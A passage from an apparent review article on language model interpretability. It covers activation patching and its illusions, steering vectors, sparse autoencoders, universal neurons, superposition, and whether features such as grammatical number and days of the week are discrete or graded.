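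The direction seems to carry grammatical number only because the patch moves the third number to a value it never normally has. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) introduced this interpretability illusion with a similar three-unit network, along with a check for it. The researcher removes the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers and patches again. Here that leaves only the third number, which is 0 in both sentences, so the effect disappears.

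The illusion also occurs in a real language model that completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to". According to figures that *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites from earlier work, patching an illusory direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. A direction is suspect when patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole vector, but this doesn't prove an illusion, because the same was true of a direction that the earlier researchers had validated. Some researchers also argue that such effects can be meaningful even when they use a normally dormant pathway.

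### Adding or subtracting a concept vector

Instead of copying an activation from another run, a researcher can push it along a direction associated with a concept:

h ← h + λŵ

Here ŵ has length 1 and λ sets the strength of the push. The direction might come from a probe, or from subtracting the average vector for sentences without the concept from the average for sentences with it. To erase the concept, the researcher removes whatever h contains along that direction:

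h ← h − (ŵ · h)ŵ

Both operations assume that the concept is a direction with the same meaning in every context. If the same vector works for captions and photographs, that is evidence of a common code. Varying λ gives some evidence about whether the representation is discrete, since the effect may grow gradually or jump. But the output switches abruptly between "is" and "are" when the other word becomes more probable, even if the underlying change is gradual, so the researcher has to look at the probabilities or at later activations.

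A direction that accurately predicts a feature can be a poor choice for changing the model's output. In the original two-number model, a probe on the second number is perfectly accurate, but adding its direction never changes the verb. A probe that weights both numbers equally is just as accurate, and adding λ times its direction to a singular vector changes the verb once λ exceeds √2 (about 1.4).

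Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found the same gap in the Pythia family of language models, which range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the earliest training stage that Xun examined. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, adding the probe's direction had no clear effect compared with adding random directions of the same length. It made the answers worse in four early cases and better in one. Poor performance early in training can't explain all of this, because adding the direction still had no clear effect on the fully trained models, and the largest of these were fairly good at the tasks. The study tested only one kind of intervention at one place in each model, so the models may well have used the same information along other directions.

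### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher who uses a probe has to decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from unlabelled activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following equations for an activation vector x:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

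The first line calculates how active feature i is, with ReLU turning negative values into zero. The second rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions dᵢ, weighted by those activities, plus a constant c. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions long. Templeton and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance.

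Much of what a sparse autoencoder appears to show about form comes from its own design. Each feature's direction can involve many units, so the method allows for a distributed code, but the sparsity penalty pushes it to describe each activation with only a few features. ReLU produces exact zeros, which can make a graded property look as if it switches on and off. A larger set of features may also split one concept into several. The method is better for comparing modalities, because a researcher can check whether a feature found in text also responds to images.

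Researchers often judge the features an autoencoder finds by asking a language model to describe when each is active, then testing how well the description predicts new cases. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features scored about as well as those from trained models. This may be because text itself contains rare, recognisable items and a random network preserves that structure. The features did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. Those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range in later layers.

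Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead. They kept its directions, or the patterns that activate its features, at or near their random starting values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. (The loosest version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so it could still learn something.)

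Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

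Autoencoder features are more informative when researchers test them by intervention. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a probe that classifies statements as true or false from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They ranked autoencoder features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answers were to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. In repeated runs, removing features that ranked high on both flipped an average of 10.5% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high mainly on alignment with the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing the same number of random features flipped 1.0%. The probe picked up some features that the model used and many that mattered less to its answers.

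### When the mapping is too flexible

Interventions can test a hypothesis about how a model solves a task. The researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "the subject is plural", and looks for the part of the network that plays the same role. The researcher then changes the variable in the algorithm and patches that part of the network to match. If the algorithm and the network consistently give the same answers, the algorithm is a candidate description of the network. The proportion of matching answers is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

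To find the right part, the researcher transforms the activation vector with a reversible map φ, replaces some of the resulting numbers with those from another run, and transforms the vector back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of map. With the identity map, which leaves the vector unchanged, the researcher assumes that individual units carry the variable. With a linear map, which rotates the space, the researcher assumes that directions carry it. A nonlinear map allows the variable to be encoded in almost any arrangement.

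Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no restriction on the map, any algorithm fits any network that meets a few conditions. One condition is that each layer keeps different inputs distinct. Because the vector then still contains the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do and choose an activation that produces that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Another condition is that the network can solve the task, but in the experiments the maps succeeded even with networks that could not.

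On sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy with Pythia models whose weights were still random. They also fitted the algorithm, though less perfectly, to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that could not do the task. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps did worse in the third layer, which might have suggested that the variables were mainly in earlier layers. Nonlinear maps did not do worse there.

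The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Even the nonlinear maps stayed near 50% for one algorithm in the small network, apparently because they were not powerful enough. Linear maps came close to 100% on the name task only in a fully trained model, so they can still distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has not. But a researcher who uses linear maps assumes that the code consists of directions, so cannot present this as a finding.

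### Combining the tests

Each test of a representation's form can rule out a different mistake, but none is enough to support a claim on its own. Suppose a researcher claims that a model uses one code for lemons in both words and photographs. The researcher first has to decode it by training a probe to distinguish sentences about lemons from sentences about limes, and testing the probe on photographs of the two fruits. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do much worse, and so should one trained on a model with random weights.

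The researcher then intervenes, for example by taking a run on a sentence about a lime and replacing the part of the vector along the probe's direction with its value from a photograph of a lemon. The model should now call the fruit yellow. Patching the whole vector should have a similar effect, but patching along random directions of the same length should have little effect. Finally, the researcher keeps the direction fixed and tries it on new sentences, new photographs and questions about other properties of lemons to see whether the result generalises.

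*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a design of this kind, using pairs of questions that ask whether one thing causes another or the other way round. Each pair goes entirely into either the training data or the test data, so the probe isn't tested on a near-copy of a question it was trained on. After running a control with shuffled labels, the researchers remove the relevant direction or swap the values along it.

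Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The first is that some decoder can detect it, and the second is that a stated kind of decoder can read it accurately. The third is that the researcher has found the feature's direction, and the fourth is that a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth is that the account predicts results it was not fitted to. A probe can support a claim at the second level at most. The claim about lemons needs evidence at the fifth level, and the tests on new items move it towards the sixth.

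To test whether a representation is distributed, a researcher could repeat the intervention on smaller and smaller sets of units and check whether those units also matter for other concepts. To test whether it is discrete, they could set the vector partway between its values for lemon and lime and follow it through the next few layers. If those layers move it towards the value for one fruit or the other, the model is treating the two as separate categories. If it stays in between and the model's answers change gradually, the representation is graded, at least over that range.

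## Is a concept held by one unit or spread over many?

In a local code, one unit is active for lemons and nothing else. Language models contain a few units roughly like this, but most of their units seem to respond to several largely unrelated things. One explanation is that the model stores more features than it has units.

### Units with clear roles

One way to find units worth studying is to retrain a model and see which ones reappear. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They correlated the activity of every feed-forward unit in one copy with that of every unit in the others over 100 million tokens. For comparison, they also correlated each unit with random mixtures of the units in a layer. They called a unit universal if its highest correlation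 with a real unit exceeded its highest correlation with a mixture by more than 0.5, averaged over the other copies.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 units qualified. The proportion was similar in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters (1.26%) and higher in the small GPT-2 (4.16%). Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled cut-off exists, but the comparison with mixtures of units is still informative. If the models distributed everything over their units in an arbitrary way, a mixture would match as well as a real unit does, but a few per cent of real units match better.

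These units usually have clear interpretations. The most common kind is active when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters each have a unit that responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other units respond to a comma in the previous token, to plurals, to medical text or to places in Japan.

Many of the universal units have near-duplicates in the same model. For example, several late units raise the probability that the next token is a year between 1700 and 2050, and several others lower it. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model combines several noisy estimates. The near-duplicates may instead respond to the same common inputs but to different rare ones. Either way, deleting one might have little effect.

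The clearest causal evidence concerns units that control the model's processing rather than represent anything in the text. One unit in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model ranks highest. When researchers fixed its activation at higher and higher values, the rank of the correct next token hardly changed, but the probabilities became more even. The unit does this through the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream according to its overall size. The unit adds to that size in a direction that barely affects any token's score, so normalisation shrinks all the scores together. A unit in the previous layer writes in almost the opposite direction and makes the probabilities less even.

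The researchers add that fixing a unit's value doesn't prove that the model normally uses the unit to express doubt, and in some cases raising the value made the model more confident. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) followed up by deleting units. It also describes units that affect how closely the model's predictions follow the overall frequencies of tokens, which the predictions tend to do when the model is uncertain. Deleting some of these units changed how closely the predictions followed those frequencies about as much as deleting some of the confidence units did.

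Gurnee and colleagues also found units that act as switches for attention heads. A head is effectively off when it attends only to the marker at the start of the text, because the marker's value vector adds very little to the residual stream. When they deleted one unit's contribution to a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the marker and had a larger output.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on five small GPT-2 models at three stages of training. With the same cut-off, the share of universal units rose from 4.7% at 100,000 steps to 5.7% at 300,000, and over 80% of the units that were universal at one stage were still universal at a later one. Setting all the universal units to zero substantially changed the models' predictions, particularly when the units were in the first layer.

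Setting all units except the universal ones to zero changed the predictions very little. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that about 94% of the feed-forward units contributed almost nothing, and Nandan and colleagues don't explain why. The finding needs an independent check. Even if it is right, deleting about 2,000 universal units at once shows that the group matters, but not what any one unit represents.

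### Do selective units refute distributed codes?

Psychologists debated selective units long before researchers found them in GPT-2. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, argued that such units are evidence against the tradition of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, which he understood as the view that all knowledge is distributed.

Part of Bowers's evidence came from small networks meant to model human memory. He and his colleagues trained them to recall items from short-term memory. Networks trained to recall one item at a time learned distributed codes, while those trained to recall sequences learned local ones. Bowers attributed the difference to the "superposition catastrophe", in which distributed patterns interfere with each other when they are active at the same time. Local codes avoid this interference.

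Bowers also pointed to dozens of studies that had found selective units in deep networks. In some of these, researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until it activated a chosen unit as strongly as possible. If the result was a recognisable picture, they inferred that the unit stood for what the picture showed. Bowers noted that most pictures came from output units, though some came from hidden ones. The output units are weak evidence because the designers of an image classifier assign each of them to one category in advance.

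Bowers published an earlier version of the argument in 2009, and Plaut and McClelland replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that his view of distributed representations was too narrow. A pattern over many units can include some that respond mostly to one thing, so finding a selective unit does not show that the others contribute nothing.

Deleting units is a more direct test. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2023), named after a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother, describes a network that sorted trees from other things just as well after researchers removed some units specific to one category. It also notes that there are no reports of patients losing only the ability to recognise one particular face or object. Neither observation rules out local codes, since several units may each represent the same thing.

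Bowers's evidence refutes the strong distributed account, which holds that every unit takes part in many representations. The units in GPT-2 that respond to a single word are further counterexamples. But these units are too few to support a general local account, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that individual units are the wrong level for analysing most of what a network does.

The memory experiments are harder for the distributed account to explain. A language model reading a paragraph has to keep track of many things at once, which by Bowers's reasoning should push it towards local codes. The theory of superposition describes how a distributed code could represent many things at once.

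### The mathematics of superposition

Suppose a vector h stores n features by adding up their directions:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i (say, 1 if the text mentions a lemon and 0 if it doesn't), and wᵢ is a direction of length 1. To read the feature back, a later layer can take the inner product of h with wᵢ, add a constant b and replace any negative result with zero:

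f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + b)

The inner product is made up of the feature itself and interference from the others:

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)

If there are at least as many dimensions as features, the features' directions can all be orthogonal, so that none interfere with each other. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap.

A simple case is three features in two dimensions. Suppose the features are "lemon", "hammer" and "violin", and their directions point 120 degrees apart:

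w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any two of these have an inner product of −1/2. With b = 0, the readout gives:

| Active features | h | Inner products (lemon, hammer, violin) | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Lemon | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Lemon and hammer | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

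When only "lemon" is active, its interference with the other two is negative, and the threshold removes it. When "lemon" and "hammer" are both active, each halves the other's readout. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the vector is the same as if the text had mentioned none of them.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to store amounts of red, green and blue. A dark red gets the same vector as a salmon pink, which contains all three colours. But if no colour may contain more than two of these three, every colour has its own vector. The half-strength readings in the table therefore come from using a simple readout. A decoder that can assume at most two features are active can recover "lemon" and "hammer" exactly from the same vector.

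Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If three features are each active 1% of the time, independently of one another, only about 1% of the inputs that activate any of them activate more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%. Real features are often not independent, so they can be active together more often than this. Texts that mention lemons, for example, are more likely than others to mention limes.

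Higher-dimensional spaces have much more room. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, use the fact that random directions in d dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d, which for d = 4,096 is 1/64, or roughly 0.016. Arranging the directions carefully cannot reduce every overlap much below this. However they are arranged, the largest overlap between any two of n directions is at least

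√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For three directions in two dimensions this gives 1/2, as in the example. When n is much larger than d, it approaches 1/√d.

Small overlaps still add up. If k other features are active at full strength and the directions are random, the typical interference is √(k/d). With 20 active features and 4,096 dimensions, the interference is about 0.07, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate active from inactive features almost perfectly, even with a million inactive ones. With 300 active features, it is about 0.27, and around a hundred of the million inactive features would have values of 1 or more, as if they were fully active.

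Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved bounds for features that are either on or off. If the active features are selected at random and the directions are well spread, the readout very probably identifies all of them as long as their number, k, is at most on the order of d/log n. If the readout has to succeed for every possible combination, the limit falls to the order of √d, because in the worst case all the overlaps have the same sign and the interference grows as k/√d.

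More elaborate decoders do better. Shi and colleagues report that searching for the sparsest set of features that explains a vector can work with a width roughly proportional to the number of active features. They also caution against equating storage with computation, because for some families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

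Guo and colleagues studied whether training leads to superposition, using small networks that had to compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. In one set of experiments, each input had an average of 50 active features out of 10,000 equally common ones. Narrow networks gave some features a clear direction and barely represented the rest. Wider networks represented more features, and beyond a critical width they represented all of them. At every width, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

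The critical width grows in proportion to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number that are active. For these inputs the expression equals about 265, so the predicted critical width for 10,000 features is in the hundreds. When some features were more common than others, the networks represented the common ones first.

This gives supporters of the distributed account an answer to Bowers. Distributed patterns can be active together without a superposition catastrophe if there are few enough of them and a threshold removes the interference. But Guo and colleagues chose the features in advance. Nobody knows the full list of features in a trained language model, so it is much harder to show that the model uses superposition.

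### Why units with many meanings do not prove superposition

Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen feed-forward units in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they were typically polysemantic, meaning active in several unrelated contexts. Something similar occurs in brains. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention that a human brain cell famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

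Superposition would produce polysemantic units, since a layer with more features than units can't give each feature its own. But a layer can have them without superposition. If one unit stands for "sour" and another for "yellow", rotating the code by 45 degrees turns their directions into:

sour = (0.71, 0.71), yellow = (−0.71, 0.71)

Someone recording from either unit would now call it polysemantic. But the two features' directions are still orthogonal, so a later layer can recover the full value of each feature even when both are active.

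For this reason, Shi and colleagues favour a definition of superposition that doesn't mention units. The features' directions must overlap, and a decoder of a stated kind must be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Rotation is a particularly plausible explanation in the residual stream, where the architecture gives individual units no special status. It is less plausible for feed-forward units, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

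Comparisons between networks provide indirect evidence that real models superpose features rather than only rotating them. Superposition lowers similarity scores between networks, while rotation leaves them unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that pretrained vision and language models agreed more closely in the features recovered by sparse autoencoders than in their raw activations, as superposition predicts. But an autoencoder also discards whatever it can't reconstruct, and this alone might increase the agreement.

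### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tried to list the features of a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that were active at least once.

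Most of the features tested did not closely match any single unit in the model. For 82% of a random selection, no feed-forward unit in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Randomly chosen features were also easier to describe than randomly chosen units. To the extent that the features belong to the model, it represents many concepts as single directions, each involving many units.

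One feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers held its activity at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to other programming mistakes, such as dividing by zero. Raising its activity made the model predict an error message for correct code, and lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the mistake.

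A third feature responded to the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. Raising its activity made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

The model never reaches ten times a feature's maximum by itself, so such experiments show what the feature can do to the output more than what it normally does. Deleting a feature that is already active is a fairer test. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The two active features whose deletion most reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" were the one for wanting to be alone and the one for sadness.

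Korznikov and colleagues later found that largely random autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones, so a meaningful label and a successful edit are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the directions the model itself uses. Finding 12 million features doesn't prove superposition either, even though that is far more than the number of dimensions in any ordinary residual stream, because researchers choose how many features an autoencoder can have.

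That choice also affects how many features a concept seems to have. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. Concepts that are rarer in text need a larger autoencoder. The researchers estimated that an autoencoder would need about a billion active features before it had one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

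A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A larger autoencoder might have a single feature for the city, even though the model is the same.

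## Do representations fall into discrete categories or vary by degree?

A discrete representation takes values in separate groups, whereas a graded one also takes intermediate values, which have intermediate effects. Representing English seems to require both kinds. A subject takes either "is" or "are", but similarity in meaning, such as that between "swift" and "fast", varies by degree. Boleda points out that grammar isn't always clear-cut either, since English speakers accept both "A group of students is crossing the street" and "A group of students are crossing the street".

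### How one mechanism can do both

The sigmoid is graded for inputs near zero and almost a switch for large ones. Attention works in a similar way. Suppose a head chooses between two earlier positions, and the first position's key matches the query better by a margin d. The softmax function gives the first position a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

which is the sigmoid again. With a margin of 0.5, the better match gets 62% of the weight, so the head blends information from both positions. With a margin of 5 it gets 99.3%, and the head in effect copies from one position and ignores the other. Training can turn a blending head into a copying one simply by making its query vectors longer, because a query ten times as long produces a margin ten times as large.

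The architecture therefore permits both discrete and graded behaviour. Boleda argues that trained models use both, and that they are a synthesis of the symbolic and continuous traditions in the study of language. In her view, models learn near-discrete processing mainly for grammar, where symbolic theories have worked best, and graded codes for word meanings.

### The case for near-discrete grammar

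Some of Boleda's evidence comes from single units. In 2019, Bau and colleagues studied a pre-transformer translation network. When they changed one unit's activation at the word "supported" in "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", the French translation switched from the past tense ("a appuyé") to the present ("appuie"). Changing another unit turned the Spanish for "The interested parties" from the feminine "Las partes interesadas" into the masculine "Los partidos interesados". Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so this second change required a different noun, which also changed the meaning, because "partidos" can only mean political parties.

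Other evidence comes from attention heads that follow one syntactic relation. One head in BERT, an early transformer, links possessives to their nouns. In the phrase "its giant Renton, Walsh, plant", it attends sharply from "its" to "plant", across five intervening tokens. But another BERT head spreads its attention widely and has no clear interpretation.

The most detailed case is a circuit (a set of connected parts that together perform a task) that Wang and colleagues found in the smallest GPT-2 in 2023. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". One group of attention heads detects that "John" occurs twice. A second group uses this to stop a third group from attending to "John". The third group copies whichever name it attends to, which is now "Mary". Merullo and colleagues later found the same circuit in a larger GPT-2, where some of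 its parts also helped with a different task, naming the colour of an object.

When Wang and colleagues deleted the heads in the circuit that copy the name, backup heads took over and the model could still do the task to some extent. Boleda also cites an inspection of every head in the smallest GPT-2, which found that around 90% had several unrelated roles. She accepts that a code with so much duplication and sharing is distributed by Hinton's definition. She bases her argument on the remaining tenth of the heads, and on researchers having been able to recover a readable algorithm at all.

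### A small causal part can still be graded

Boleda's definition of near-discrete processing requires only a small part with an interpretable causal role, and she admits that the definition is fuzzy. A more serious problem is that it measures how concentrated a code is, and a concentrated code can still have continuous values.

Suppose one unit stores how formal a text is, from 0 for a text message to 1 for a contract, and later layers choose more formal words as the value rises. The unit meets the definition because it is small, causal and interpretable, but its value varies continuously. The unit in GPT-2 Medium that makes the model's predictions gradually more even is a similar, real example. A distributed code can also be discrete. The invented code for animals that chase one another spreads each animal over four units but allows only six patterns.

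Much of Boleda's evidence therefore concerns how many units a code uses. The sharply focused attention heads come closer to showing discreteness, since putting nearly all the weight on one position is almost all-or-nothing. To test whether the tense unit is discrete, a researcher would need to raise its value in small steps and see whether later activations change smoothly or jump.

### Grammatical number in three models

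A better starting point is the range of values a feature takes in ordinary sentences. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters). They compared pairs such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees", and measured the model's preference for singular or plural forms across 367 verbs.

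One feature showed why interventions alone are not enough. Raising its value at the end of such sentences made plural verbs much more likely, as expected of a feature that encodes a plural main subject. But when the model processed the sentences normally, the feature followed the number of the other noun ("woman" in this example), and the model did not use it for agreement with the main subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that a genuine number feature should have two separate ranges of values, one for each kind of context.

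The screening rule was looser than that. It required a Cliff's delta of at least 0.7, which is the chance that the plural sentence in a random pair has the higher value minus the chance that it has the lower one. A feature can reach 0.7 if the plural sentence is higher in 85% of pairs and lower in 15%, so the two ranges can overlap. The autoencoders also made a clean separation more likely, because their main design keeps only the strongest features in each vector and sets the rest to zero.

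The features that passed nearly all marked nouns as plural. Only the longest sentences yielded features for singular nouns in the small model. Linguists call such a code privative, meaning that one value is a mark and the other is the absence of the mark. Solinsky and Pakhomov then repeated the search in two larger models. They gave the feature its singular value in a plural sentence, or the reverse, and calculated how much of the gap in verb preference the swap closed. For the feature with the strongest singularising effect on sentences like those about the dogs, the results were:

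| Model | Removing the plural mark | Adding the plural mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 64% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 69% |

Removing the mark had the larger effect in two of the models but not in Llama. No swap closed the whole gap, so none of these features fully controls number.

The smallest model's plural features also depended on meaning. One was strongest on words for people, another on concrete objects such as lamps and trucks, and a third on words related to art, learning and religion. A rule that ignored meaning would need only one feature. The larger models came closer to this, each with a single dominant plural feature.

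The small model also combines singular and plural information by degree. After "The boys that the mother", the verb should be singular, but the model copies the plural information from "boys" onto the words that follow, which pushes it towards a plural verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the copied feature, the model's preference for singular verbs increased. The noun's number may be discrete while the choice of verb depends on a sum of competing influences.

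### Days of the week on a circle

Every feature discussed so far has been a direction along which a value can rise or fall. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need at least two dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its space splits it into parts that are either independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, because a model could store each separately, but a circular feature is irreducible, because a point's horizontal position limits its possible vertical positions.

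Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral. If Monday is day 0, day k lies at

(cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7))

If a model spaces the seven days evenly around a circle, neighbouring days are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart, and adding three days is a rotation of 154.3 degrees. This rotation takes Monday from (1, 0) to Thursday's position at (−0.90, 0.43). It takes Friday from 205.7 to 360 degrees, which is Monday's position, so the model would need no special rule for counting past the end of the week.

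The circle also makes some pairs of days more alike than others, a pattern that seven arbitrary symbols would not have. The inner product between Monday and Tuesday is 0.62, between Monday and Wednesday −0.22, and between Monday and Thursday −0.90.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, so having a circle is not enough for a model to answer these questions reliably.

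In the two larger models, the researchers moved the day's point on the circle to another day and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the one for the other day. Later layers therefore use the circle to identify the day, but this experiment does not show how they add two days to it.

### Adding without turning the circle

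In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month is six months after August. They found that the model computes an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 into February, rather than adding by rotation.

The model combines the month and the number of months in layer 18, at the last position in the question. Probes could not reliably find a circular representation of the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25. When Feucht and colleagues patched the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers such questions without patching. When they patched from questions about months into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never named a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but produced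 different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a number from 1 to 12 at this stage.

The sum itself lies on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle with period T, the number n is at an angle of 360°n/T. So 14 is at 0 degrees on the circle with period 2, 288 degrees on the one with period 5 and 144 degrees on the one with period 10. 4 has the same three angles, but on the circle with period 20 it is at 72 degrees, while 14 is at 252.

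No circle in the set separates 14 from 114, because 100 is a multiple of every period. This fits the extra hundreds in the patching results. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model can add such small numbers without representing the hundreds. A code that also had a straight axis would distinguish 14 from 114. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported such a code in 2025, a helix that represents each number by its position around circles and along a line.

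A curved code can still be discrete. On the circle with period 2, whole numbers occupy only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. Feucht and colleagues traced addition to just 28 feed-forward units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. These units form separate groups for separate periods, which is near-discrete by the standard Boleda applies to grammar. However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to steer the answers, so other parts of the vector probably encode the sum too.

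### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days of the week lie on a circle, clustered at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. This pattern alone does not show that positions between the days have any meaning. They then found that "very early on Monday" moved the vector towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

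Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested how Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and a large GPT-2 respond to vectors that lie between those for the days of the week. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average vectors for the seven days. Using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," they moved the vector in an early layer along this curve at a steady speed. The late-layer activations and the output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, which suggests that the model increasingly treats an intermediate vector as one day or the next.

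Part of the effect arises because the names of the days are separate words in the output. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those words from the measurement, the steps became smaller but did not disappear. Moving the vector in a late layer gave a smoother result, probably because few layers remained to sharpen the difference. An experimenter who intervened only near the output could mistake a discrete code for a graded one.

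Times of day do not fill the gaps between days on the circle. Clock times moved the vector around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector halfway to the next day in unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by between one and two hours, so the model represents the hour separately.

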